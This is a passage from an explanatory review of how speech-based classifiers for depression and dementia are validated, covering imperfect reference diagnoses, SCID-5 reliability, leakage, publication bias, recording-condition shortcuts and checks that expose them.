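Questionnaires are the cheapest option. On the PHQ-9, patients rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, and researchers usually count a total of 10 or more out of 27 as depression. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier studies of speech and depression took their labels from a single questionnaire. Its own labels came from an earlier edition of the SCID. The study covered 550 telephone recordings from 267 people, made during hospital treatment for depression or at follow-up. Judged against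 the SCID interview, the speech classifier had a balanced accuracy of 66% and the PHQ-9 cutoff had 73%. A classifier that reproduced every PHQ-9 label would therefore have scored only 73%.

Columbia Psychiatry describes the SCID-5 as a semi-structured interview guide that a clinician or trained professional uses to make the main diagnoses in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. It is more thorough than a questionnaire but still relies on what the patient reports, because no blood test or scan can confirm depression.

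Alzheimer's disease has biological tests, such as amyloid imaging, which shows deposits of a protein that can build up in the brain years before symptoms appear. Amyloid imaging is a suitable reference for a tool that looks for candidates for anti-amyloid drugs, a use that Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026) foresee in *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*. It is less suitable for a tool meant to detect cognitive impairment, since some people with amyloid are unimpaired and some people with dementia have no amyloid. Evidence that speech reveals amyloid is limited. In one study that Saunders and colleagues describe, unimpaired people with amyloid paused more per word than those without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

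### How errors in the reference lower measured accuracy

Suppose a condition affects 200 of 1,000 people, and the reference diagnosis has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The reference correctly labels 160 of the 200 as ill but misses the other 40, and it also labels 80 of the 800 healthy people as ill. A classifier that is never wrong would therefore disagree with the reference on 120 people.

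| | Reference: ill | Reference: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (the 200 who are ill) | 160 | 40 |
| Not flagged (the 800 who are healthy) | 80 | 720 |

The perfect classifier appears to have a sensitivity of 160/240 (67%) and a specificity of 720/760 (95%) because the reference diagnosis is wrong in every case where the classifier disagrees with it.

The size of this effect depends on how common the condition is. With the same reference, a perfect classifier would appear to have 89% sensitivity if half the participants were ill, but 30% if 5% were. A tool can therefore seem to get much worse when researchers move from a balanced research sample to primary care, even if its true accuracy stays the same.

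An imperfect classifier also appears less accurate than it is, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the reference. In the example, a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 85% would appear to have a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 81%. If its mistakes coincide with those of the reference, it can appear more accurate than it is. A classifier that copied the reference exactly, errors included, would score 100% on both measures and appear to beat the perfect classifier.

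Training can push a classifier toward such copying because the classifier can learn systematic mistakes in its labels, though not random ones. Suppose a memory test wrongly labels many people with little schooling as impaired. Vocabulary also reflects schooling, so a speech classifier trained on those labels can learn to repeat the error. Statistical corrections for an imperfect reference often assume that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reference's, which would be false here.

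### Kintsugi's argument about the SCID-5

Kintsugi, a California company, developed a tool to detect signs of depression in short voice recordings. Its founder, Grace Chang, argued to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025 that the limits of the reference call for more realistic expectations. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), she calls the SCID-5 "a little bit shaky as ground truth", gives its kappa as 0.28, and argues that even a perfect model would show a sensitivity and specificity of only 75%. Her slides, Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe 75% as a lower bound with a 95% confidence interval.

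Kappa measures how much two assessors agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom two clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Suppose both clinicians interview the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. They agree that 15 patients have it and that 55 do not, so pₒ is 0.70. If they had assigned their diagnoses at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58, of the patients. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.29. When one clinician diagnoses depression, the other concurs only half the time, even though they agree on 70 of the 100 patients.

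Turning kappa into a limit on accuracy requires further assumptions. The simplest are that half the participants are ill, that each interview has the same probability *a* of being right for ill and healthy people, and that the mistakes in two interviews are unrelated. Two interviews then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa works out to (2a − 1)², which gives

a = (1 + √κ) / 2

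Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier judged against a single interview would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of *a*. A kappa of 0.28 gives 76%, close to Chang's figure, so her arithmetic is plausible if the kappa is right.

However, the kappa almost certainly comes from a different kind of interview. Chang named no source, but 0.28 matches the pooled figure for major depressive disorder in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). In those trials, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way and then completed a symptom checklist. The researchers chose this over structured research interviews to measure how reliable diagnosis was in ordinary practice. They also kept patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the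 United States and Canada, Part III*. The figure therefore measures the reliability of routine diagnosis, which structured interviews are meant to improve.

Most published figures for structured interviews are much higher. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, pooled retest studies of several kinds of structured interview and found a kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders, which would put the limit at about 90%. For the SCID-5, *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites earlier retest results for major depression with a kappa of at least 0.75. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater watched videos of a tenth of the SCID-5 interviews, and the kappa was 0.84. Agreement is easier to reach this way than in a retest because both raters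 judge the same answers.

The result most favorable to Kintsugi comes from *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders* (Shabani, Masoumian et al., 2021), which tested a Persian translation of the interview in Tehran. When two interviewers were present at the same interview, their diagnoses of depressive disorders correlated at 0.95. When an interviewer saw patients again 7 to 10 days later, the first and second diagnoses correlated at only 0.40. This correlation is close to kappa if both interviews produce similar numbers of diagnoses, so it would put the limit at about 82%. Some patients were in the first week of a hospital stay, so genuine improvement may explain part of the disagreement.

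An imperfect interview does limit measured accuracy, as Chang argued, but the 0.28 figure greatly overstates the problem for the SCID-5. On these figures, errors in the reference diagnosis cannot explain the whole shortfall of a tool that scores 75%. The 90% limit is also uncertain, because kappa does not account for mistakes that both interviewers make. For example, if a patient hides her symptoms from both, they will agree on the wrong diagnosis.

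In the field trials, kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, the DSM-5 category that includes dementia. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic but 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The reference diagnosis may therefore be much less dependable for tools meant to detect early impairment than for those meant to detect established dementia.

### When the tool and the reference share information

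Measured accuracy can also be too high when the reference diagnosis draws on the same information as the classifier. Saunders and colleagues point out that clinical cognitive tests already include speech tasks such as category naming and picture description. Suppose a memory clinic diagnoses impairment partly because a patient named few animals. A classifier that counts the animals in a recording of that test will tend to agree with the diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis is right. The SB-C faces this risk wherever clinicians base their diagnoses on the same word-list and animal-naming tasks.

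The overlap was more direct in an early Kintsugi pilot study of 132 people, where the plan was to feed audio from the SCID interview itself into the tool. Someone who reports low mood in a SCID interview gets follow-up questions about it, so the recording can reflect the course of the interview as well as the patient's voice. A later Kintsugi pilot removed this overlap by recording participants outside the interview as they responded to three prompts of their choice.

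Bauer and colleagues' study falls between these two designs. Their recordings came from interviews used to rate the severity of depression, while the SCID provided the reference diagnosis. The classifier did not use the words, but people may sound different when they describe their symptoms than when they talk about something else. The classifier could therefore be less accurate in everyday conversation.

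A tool's measured accuracy also rises if the assessor sees its output. Suppose a tool with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 80% is tested on 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. A specialist who would otherwise be right every time sees the tool's results and adopts them in a quarter of the cases where she disagrees. She changes 15 correct diagnoses to "healthy" and 40 to "ill". Compared with her revised diagnoses, the tool appears to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. This influence, known as automation bias in ordinary consultations, introduces errors into the diagnoses that researchers use to check the tool in a validation study.

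### Replacing unreliable training labels

Large speech datasets often include volunteers who report their own diagnoses, which may be mistaken or out of date. In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (October 2026), Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues tested whether cognitive test scores could provide better labels. The 720 training participants, only 36 of whom came through clinics, answered spoken questions on the online platform CognoMemory and took tests of attention, executive function (planning and mental control) and memory.

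The researchers tried nine ways of assigning new labels, combining three kinds of threshold with the three areas of cognition. The best used memory scores. A score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average counted as mild cognitive impairment, and one at least 2.5 below counted as dementia. If a participant had a score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, that score took precedence. The researchers then trained language models on transcripts with the old and new labels and tested the models on 150 other people, whose clinical diagnoses they left unchanged.

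They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. The table compares the original labels with the best memory-based ones.

| Test data | People | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CognoMemory, impaired or healthy | 150 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| CognoMemory, three groups | 150 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pitt, impaired or healthy | 292 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
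| ADReSS, impaired or healthy | 48 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PROCESS-2, impaired or healthy | 400 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| PROCESS-2, three groups | 400 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The gains on outside data are encouraging, but the datasets are not fully independent. PROCESS-2 participants used the same platform, CognoMemory, as the training group. ADReSS consists of recordings selected from the Pitt corpus, so ADReSS and Pitt do not provide separate confirmation. In a set of 48 people, a gain of 0.05 amounts to two or three individuals, and Pahar and colleagues ran no significance tests on the outside data. Still, the same memory-based method came first on every outside dataset, which would be surprising if it had merely suited the original test group.

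Cognitive scores did not always improve the labels. When the researchers took thresholds for attention or executive function from another study, the F1 score on the outside datasets fell by 0.08 to 0.12. Part of the gain from the memory labels may have come from extra training data, since the new method could label 140 people without a confirmed diagnosis.

Pahar and colleagues conclude that label quality limits performance more than model design does. Their results support this for a dataset in which 95% of participants came from outside clinics, though they compared only three related language models. A project that starts with careful clinical diagnoses would probably gain less from relabeling. The new labels also changed what the models learned to predict, from a reported diagnosis to performance on a memory test. This was acceptable because the researchers kept the clinical diagnoses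 for testing. If they had relabeled the test participants too, they would have measured only how well speech predicts a memory score.

### What to fix before the study starts

The assessors must not see the tool's output. Participants should not see it before their interview either, because it could change their answers. The people who process the recordings must not know the diagnoses. Chang told the FDA committee that Kintsugi's main study was double-blind, and the company's later pilot also withheld the tool's prediction from participants.

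The protocol also needs a rule for adjudication, the process for settling disagreements between assessors. Commonly, two specialists assess each patient independently and a third decides if they differ. Under the simple assumptions used for kappa, this raises the probability of a correct diagnosis to 86% if each specialist alone is right 76% of the time, and to 97% if each is right 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if all three watch the same video, since they all miss whatever the patient left out. Kintsugi lists the adjudication process for its main study among the topics of a 2024 meeting with the FDA. A limit calculated from single interviews would not apply directly to an adjudicated diagnosis.

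Researchers should report the assessors' kappa as measured before adjudication in the study's own patients, rather than cite a figure from elsewhere. They should also decide in advance how to handle patients on whom the specialists cannot agree, because excluding them leaves the easier cases and makes the tool look better.

The right interval between recording and diagnosis depends on how fast the condition changes. For depression it should be the same day or close to it, as in Kintsugi's later pilot, because mood can change within a week. For dementia a few weeks is usually acceptable, but an old diagnosis is not. Pahar and colleagues give the example of a volunteer who still reports mild cognitive impairment after progressing to dementia. A classifier that correctly detects the dementia would then be marked wrong.

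Finally, patients the tool does not flag also need the reference assessment. In the doctor's practice, the tool flagged 170 patients and missed 20 who had the condition. If specialists had assessed only the 170, they would not have found the 20 missed cases, and the tool's sensitivity would have appeared to be 100% instead of 80%. If assessing everyone costs too much, researchers can assess a random sample of the unflagged patients and weight the results to represent the whole group.

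## Why accuracy measured inside one dataset is too high

A classifier built on repeatable features and careful diagnoses can still do much worse in a clinic than in the study that introduced it. Most published accuracy figures for speech come from internal validation, and three problems inflate them. Small studies can produce high accuracy by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish those results. Information about the test recordings can reach the model during training (leakage). A dataset can also contain shortcuts, which are cues such as room noise that separate patients from healthy volunteers but aren't signs of disease. Larger samples reduce the first problem and careful data splitting prevents leakage, but neither removes shortcuts.

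### Smaller studies report higher accuracy

A classifier that learns from more people should get better, or at worst stay the same. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, found the opposite pattern in published work. They combined three reviews covering 77 studies of speech and dementia, which yielded 59 classifiers for telling patients from cognitively healthy people. For Alzheimer's disease, the line that best fitted the results was

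reported accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size)

For other kinds of cognitive impairment, reported accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at every sample size. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in statistical software, the line gives 86% accuracy for a study of 50 people and 77% for one of 500.

Berisha and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting and publication bias, but part of it could have harmless causes. Larger studies may include milder or more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and the analysis did not adjust for severity. The analysis also used only the best model from any paper that reported several, which inflates accuracy most in small studies.

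A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data, which happens easily when a study has many features and few speakers. If a team records 25 patients and 25 healthy volunteers and computes 1,000 features that are pure noise, about 50 features will differ between the groups by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with the diagnosis, compared with only about 0.15 if the study had 500 speakers. A linear classifier with 49 distinct features can separate 50 speakers perfectly, even if the diagnoses are random. The ComParE 2016 feature set, which many speech studies use, has 6,373 features.

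Extra features also leave gaps in the training data. If ten features can each be high or low, there are 1,024 combinations, and 100 speakers cover fewer than a tenth of them. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, call these gaps blind spots. Two classifiers can give the same result for nearly every speaker in a study but different results for most patients in a blind spot, and researchers cannot tell from the study's data which one is right.

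Testing on held-out speakers reveals when a classifier has only memorized its training data, but the result is unreliable if the test set is small. The 2021 paper describes a study of brain scans and depression in which accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% across test sets of 100 people and from 35% to 95% across test sets of 20.

Selective publication turns this variation into a bias. Suppose many teams each build a classifier whose true accuracy is 70%, and a team publishes only if its test result is at least 75%. With 20 people in the test, about 42% of the teams reach 75% by luck, and their published results average 80%. With 100 people, about 16% reach it, and the average is 77%. A team that has spent years recording 1,000 people will probably publish whatever it finds, so its figure will be close to 70%. Reported accuracy therefore falls as studies get larger, even though no team in this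 example made a technical mistake.

### Working back to a realistic figure

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this explanation into a model that estimates true accuracy from published results. In simplified form, it says that

average published accuracy = A + a·nᵇ + z/√n + selection

where n is the sample size and A is the accuracy the field would reach with unlimited data. Because a and b are negative, a·nᵇ is the accuracy lost to a shortage of training data, and it shrinks as n grows. The first two terms together give the true learning curve. The term z/√n is the gain from overfitting to the test data, and the last term is the gain from publishing only results above some threshold.

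In one of the problems Saidi and colleagues simulated, true accuracy rises from 67% with 50 participants to 74% with 1,000, while overfitting alone makes the average reported accuracy fall from 79% to 76%. Their correction method recovered the true curve from such inflated results without knowing the publication threshold. When they applied it to published speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, most of the reported accuracies lay above the 95% confidence band around the corrected curve.

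How far to trust the correction is less clear. The main comparison with later large studies covers three problems in brain imaging:

| Brain-imaging problem | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

Saidi and colleagues suggest that the model in the large autism study could improve further, but it is at least as likely that the corrected estimate was still too high. Good evidence supports correcting accuracy estimates for speech downward, but the exact size of the correction is uncertain.

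### Leakage

Held-out speakers provide a fair test only if nothing about them has influenced the model. This fails most obviously when the same person appears in both the training and the test data. The Pitt corpus, the public collection that dementia researchers use most, consists largely of people describing the "Cookie Theft" kitchen scene, and it contains 548 examples from 290 people. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025), which reports those figures, avoided the problem by using only each person's last transcript. If a team instead assigns recordings to five folds at random, and a test speaker has two recordings, the other one has about an 80% chance of being in the training data. The model can then recognize the voice and repeat the diagnosis attached to the training recording.

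Choosing features on the whole dataset causes a less visible leak. Suppose the team takes the same 1,000 noise features and 50 speakers, picks the ten features that differ most between the groups across all 50 speakers, and only then runs cross-validation. The accuracy will typically be above 80%, although the classifier would be right half the time on new people. Data from the held-out speakers was used to choose the features, so those features separate the groups among them too. Setting the threshold or rescaling the features with all the data can leak information in the same way, usually with a smaller effect.

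Reporting the best of many runs also uses the test data to choose the model. Most training procedures involve random choices, such as the initial weights or the division of speakers into groups, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. If a team tries 50 seeds and reports only the best result, the reported accuracy is too high, partly because of luck.

Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, looked for these faults in 25 audio studies of depression, all from a systematic review they chose because it had filtered for better-quality studies. They judged that 12 had leakage or a high risk of it, usually because the same speakers appeared in training and test data. Only one study averaged its results over several random seeds. Twenty used the same small dataset, DAIC-WOZ, which consists of 189 interviews conducted by an animated character that a hidden person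 controlled.

Some of the 12 cases are weak. The stated evidence for two studies is that the training and validation curves "match suspiciously", and for a third that the paper deals with speaker identity. About eight cases have a concrete fault, such as code that puts the same speakers on both sides of the data split.

The studies suspected of leakage reported about the same average performance as the others. Sha and colleagues list each study's Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. The average is 0.57 for the 12 suspect studies and 0.56 for the other 13. Leakage could still have inflated results, since the studies differ in many other ways. But the similar averages suggest that removing the suspect studies from the review would not produce a realistic estimate, probably because the remaining ones have other problems.

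To isolate the effect of repeated speakers, the researchers ran an experiment with data from Bridge2AI, a North American project that collects voice recordings from specialty clinics. They cut each recording of a read passage in half and reduced each half to 60 averaged sound features. A simple classifier labeled each second half by a vote among the five most similar first halves in its training data. The training data excluded the test speakers in one condition and could include their first halves in the other. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

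| | New speakers | Repeated speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Youden's J | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Accuracy barely changed because only about 13% of participants had depression, so the large gain in sensitivity affected few people. The experiment probably understates the problem, since a speaker's own first half supplied at most one of the five votes. Accuracy also varied with the choice of seed, ranging from 0.50 to 0.76 across the 50 seeds.

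Danylenko and Unold (2025) ran a similar test in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, using a neural network that predicted depression severity from DAIC-WOZ audio. Severity was the score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item version of the PHQ-9 that runs from 0 to 24. The researchers cut the interviews into utterances and divided them into five folds in two ways. The first was by utterance, so one person's utterances could be in both the training and test data, and the second was by person. They also held out a separate group of participants from both procedures.

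| Average error, in PHQ-8 points | Folds split by utterance | Folds split by person |
|---|---|---|
| In cross-validation | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| On the separate participants | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Splitting the data by utterance made the model look much more accurate, but it performed slightly worse on new people. Predicting the average score for everyone gave an error of 5.1 on the separate participants, so even the model developed with a split by participant had learned almost nothing. Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed, 54 relied on a single run and only 20 reported results on a held-out test set. Six clearly had the same people in both the training and evaluation data, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell.

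Sha and colleagues also tested whether models could detect depression after these faults were removed. They split the Bridge2AI participants by speaker and averaged results over many seeds, and no model achieved a Youden's J above 0.08. One network overfitted when trained to detect loneliness. Its J on the training speakers rose from −0.03 to 0.79 in ten passes through the data, while its J on new speakers averaged −0.11.

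This negative result is useful but limited. The researchers could not get the raw audio, so they used precomputed features and did not try the large pretrained speech networks. They also did not tune their models. Many participants came to the clinics with voice or neurological disorders, which could hide whatever effect depression has on speech. Standard sound features failed in this group, but better features or a different speaking task might succeed.

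### Nested cross-validation, split by speaker

The standard protection against leakage is to put every choice inside the training data. Nested cross-validation does this with one loop inside another:

1. Divide the speakers, not the recordings, into five groups, so that everything one person said stays together.
2. Set one group aside. Using only the other four, run a second cross-validation to choose the features, the model settings and the threshold.
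3. Train a model on all four groups with those choices, and test it once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the test, then average the five results.
5. Run the whole procedure again with different random divisions and seeds, and report the average and the spread.

The five rounds may select different features, so the result estimates how well the whole procedure works rather than any one model. If the procedure is unstable, the scores will vary widely between rounds.

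Nested cross-validation cannot correct for choices that researchers made before they started. By 2024, 543 papers had cited the Pitt corpus. If a team picks a method because it worked well on Pitt in an earlier paper, and then tests it on Pitt, the team has already used the test speakers' diagnoses, even if its own code is flawless. Nested cross-validation also cannot stop a model from relying on shortcuts. If the patients' recordings contain a hum that the controls' recordings lack, the hum is in every fold, and a model can score well by detecting it.

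### Shortcuts: the COVID-19 audio study

The model from Saidi and colleagues assumes that accuracy is less inflated in larger samples, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails when another variable acts as a proxy for the diagnosis. It can fail badly, as Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) show in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, which examined whether a phone could detect COVID-19 from someone's voice or cough. By July 2022 they had found 93 papers reporting evidence that it could, 44 of them with an AUC or comparable score above 0.90.

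One study, part of the UK government's response to the COVID-19 pandemic, had 67,842 participants, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a PCR swab. Each person recorded a spoken sentence, three sharp breaths out and deliberate coughs. With a random split that put each participant in either the training set or the test set, but not both, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence.

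Recruitment made symptoms and infection much more closely correlated in the study (0.66) than they would be in a general population with 2% infected (0.15). Most of the volunteers from the national testing service had taken a swab because they felt ill, while those from a survey that tested a random sample of the population were more often both healthy and uninfected. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting signs of any illness in the recordings.

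To test this, Coppock and colleagues built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The two groups had equal numbers of people in each combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and six symptom variables, including cough and sore throat. They also built a test set that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

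| Test set | AUC from the spoken sentence |
|---|---|
| Random split of all participants | 0.846 |
| Resembling the general population | 0.733 |
| Matched on symptoms and other factors | 0.619 |

The first drop roughly reflects how the study recruited people, and the second reflects symptoms that anyone could report without a recording. In the general-population set, a detector based only on whether a person had any symptom would have an AUC of (0.65 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.725. The audio classifier did hardly better. A model using a symptom questionnaire and basic personal details scored 0.757, and adding the audio raised this to 0.787. That gain was statistically clear, but when the researchers weighed the benefit of preventing infections against the harm of needless isolation, the combined model was better in some situations and worse in others.

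COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so matching a test set on symptoms removes part of the disease's true effect along with the bias. The AUC of 0.619 therefore indicates only whether the voice contains information that the symptoms do not. Even this figure may be too high, because exploratory analyses suggested that unmeasured differences, such as the recording environment, explained some of it. Training the classifier on matched data raised the AUC only to 0.635.

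The large sample made the 95% confidence interval around 0.846 narrow (0.838 to 0.854), but it did not correct the bias from recruitment. Recruiting another 60,000 people by the same routes would have narrowed the interval further without moving it closer to the true value. Dementia studies face the same risk when patients come from a memory clinic and healthy volunteers answer an advertisement.

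### Shortcuts in the Pitt corpus

For dementia, the most striking evidence comes from the silent parts of recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) named *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. They extracted the silent stretches from each Pitt recording, joined them together and trained a wav2vec 2.0 network on them to tell patients from controls. They repeated this after removing background noise and evening out the volume, and also with Mandarin recordings of the same picture task from a hospital in Shanghai.

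| What the network heard | Pitt, original | Pitt, noise removed | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence was more informative than speech about whether a participant had Alzheimer's disease. The network was given silence that had been joined together and cut to a fixed length, so it could not simply measure how long people paused. In another test, a network trained only on participants' speech used the interviewer's speech to classify whether the participant had Alzheimer's disease, with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The interviewer presumably did not have the disease, so the network was probably picking up the room, microphone and tape, which were the same for both voices.

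Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other recording conditions, but do not establish why the two groups' recordings differed. *ASR-Agnostic Multimodal Spectrotemporal Modeling for Early Dementia Detection* (2026) reports that the corpus was recorded from 1983 to 2006 on varied equipment. If the share of patients changed over those years, the sound of the equipment would partly reveal the diagnosis. The accuracy of about 80% after noise removal is much closer to what similar methods achieve elsewhere, and better indicates how much diagnostic information the speech itself contains.

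Removing the noise does not fully solve the problem, though. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared the original Pitt recordings with four datasets other researchers had derived from them. One is a noise-reduced copy of the whole corpus. ADReSS and ADReSSo are smaller noise-reduced selections, balanced for age and gender, and ADReSS-M is the same selection as ADReSSo without the processing. Models trained on the cleaned selections scored higher when tested on the same kind of data. But on the Lu corpus, an independent set of 56 recordings of the same picture task, the model trained on the original noisy recordings usually did best, with an average F1 score of 0.745 over the two groups.

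The researchers then cleaned the original recordings with five different methods. Cleaning both the training and the test recordings worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but never as well as cleaning neither. Noise removal also alters the speech and can suppress quiet sounds that help separate the groups. A model trained on processed speech may also learn traces of the processing that are absent from clinic recordings.

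With only 56 test recordings, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 6 points, so a difference of a few points means little. The models also had less to learn from in the smaller datasets. The fairest comparison is between the original corpus and its noise-reduced copy, because they contain the same people. In that comparison, the models trained on the original also did better on Lu.

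This seems to conflict with the silence experiment, because a model that relies on Pitt's background noise should fail on Lu. The most likely explanation is the difference in training. Liu and colleagues adjusted the whole network, which allowed it to learn the noise, whereas Sun and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a small classifier on top. Sun and colleagues found no higher internal accuracy with the original recordings than with the cleaned ones, so their models apparently didn't rely much on the noise. A shortcut in a dataset can therefore harm some models and not others, so a developer has to test each new model for it.

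Age is another shortcut in Pitt, besides background noise. The patients are older than the controls, and age changes the voice. In Sun and colleagues' age tables, the rule "Alzheimer's disease if aged 70 or over" is right for 354 of 550 recordings, or 64%, without using the audio. Labeling every recording as Alzheimer's disease would be right for 56%. In ADReSS, where each age band contains equal numbers of patients and controls, the age rule is right exactly half the time.

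### How common are such shortcuts?

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports silence-only tests on five other clinical speech datasets. They conclude that silence often matched or beat the full recording, which suggests that the problem is widespread. The table shows their F1 scores with wav2vec 2.0 features, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

| Dataset | What the model predicted | Full recording | Silence only |
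|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Slurred speech (dysarthria) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ, extended version | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the model had to identify the recording site, and its success clearly shows that silence contains information about the room. TORGO fits the same pattern, but it has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. For depression, the tie between speech and silence may mean only that neither version worked well. About 76% of the participants were not depressed, and calling everyone healthy would score 0.66 on this measure. In MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse than speech, as expected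 if the model relies on the voice, but that test also involved only about seven speakers. Jouaiti and Ma caution that they have not shown that all the accuracy is spurious, or identified what the models picked up.

DAIC-WOZ has a better-documented shortcut in its transcripts. Danylenko and Unold cite Burdisso and colleagues, who found that models given only the interviewer's prompts matched or beat models given only the participants' answers. The hidden operator probably chose follow-up questions based on what participants had disclosed. At least 28 of the 66 papers in Danylenko and Unold's review fed the interviewer's words to the model. Among the five papers they examined in detail, the two lowest errors came from models that used the interviewer's words.

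### Checks that expose each problem

Most of the following checks need no new recordings, and a team can run them before it reports any accuracy figure.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a quarter, a half and all of the speakers | Accuracy falls as speakers are added | Overfitting or a lucky small test |
| Repeat the procedure with many seeds and speaker splits | A wide range, or a headline figure near the top of it | Selection of the best run |
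| Shuffle the diagnoses among speakers and rerun everything, including feature selection | Average accuracy stays above chance | Leakage |
| Train and test on silence only | Accuracy above chance, especially if close to that of speech | Recording conditions |
| Train and test on the interviewer's speech or words only | Accuracy above chance | Recording conditions or the course of the interview |
| Predict the diagnosis from age, sex, education and recruitment site | Accuracy close to that of the speech model | Differences between the groups |
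| Test on patients and controls matched on those factors | A large drop in accuracy | The speech model was using those factors |
| Compare with a questionnaire or short cognitive test, alone and combined with speech | Little gain from adding speech | Speech repeats what is already easy to measure |

In the shuffling test, each speaker must keep the same shuffled diagnosis across all recordings. The model can then score above chance by recognizing speakers who appear in both the training and test sets, which is the fault the test should reveal. Several shuffles are necessary because a model can score well on a single one by luck.

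Accuracy on the silent segments also needs a sensible benchmark. Breathing and faint speech can remain after the speech is cut out, so accuracy slightly above chance doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Chance accuracy doesn't rule one out either, because the model may still rely on differences that can't be detected in the pauses, such as a microphone that alters the voice or an accent more common among the patients.

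Matching is the most informative of these checks, but it also excludes the most people. Coppock and colleagues went from nearly 68,000 people to a matched test set of 1,814, and a study of 200 might have almost nobody left. Researchers can also match only on factors that were recorded. Coppock and colleagues therefore recommend planning for matching at recruitment, by collecting details such as age, symptoms and location and by enrolling people who can serve as matches. A dementia study can go further by recruiting patients and controls through the same clinics and recording them in the same rooms, with the same equipment and over the same months, so that a model can't use the recording background to tell the groups apart.

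## How many speakers are needed to build and to test a classifier

No single minimum number of speakers suits every study, partly because building a classifier and testing it are different tasks. A dataset of 800 speakers can be enough to build a classifier but far too small to test it. Developers building a classifier estimate a weight for each feature, so the number of speakers they need depends mainly on how many features they try and how strongly speech reflects the condition. Testing requires estimating only a few quantities, such as sensitivity, and the number of speakers needed depends on how precise those estimates have to be and how common the condition is.

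### Building: the shrinkage criterion

For years, the usual advice was to record at least ten people with the condition for every feature. With 20 features that means 200 cases, whether the features are excellent or nearly useless. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, proposed a formula that starts from the overfitting a team is willing to accept. It became part of a set of three criteria, which Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, summarize:

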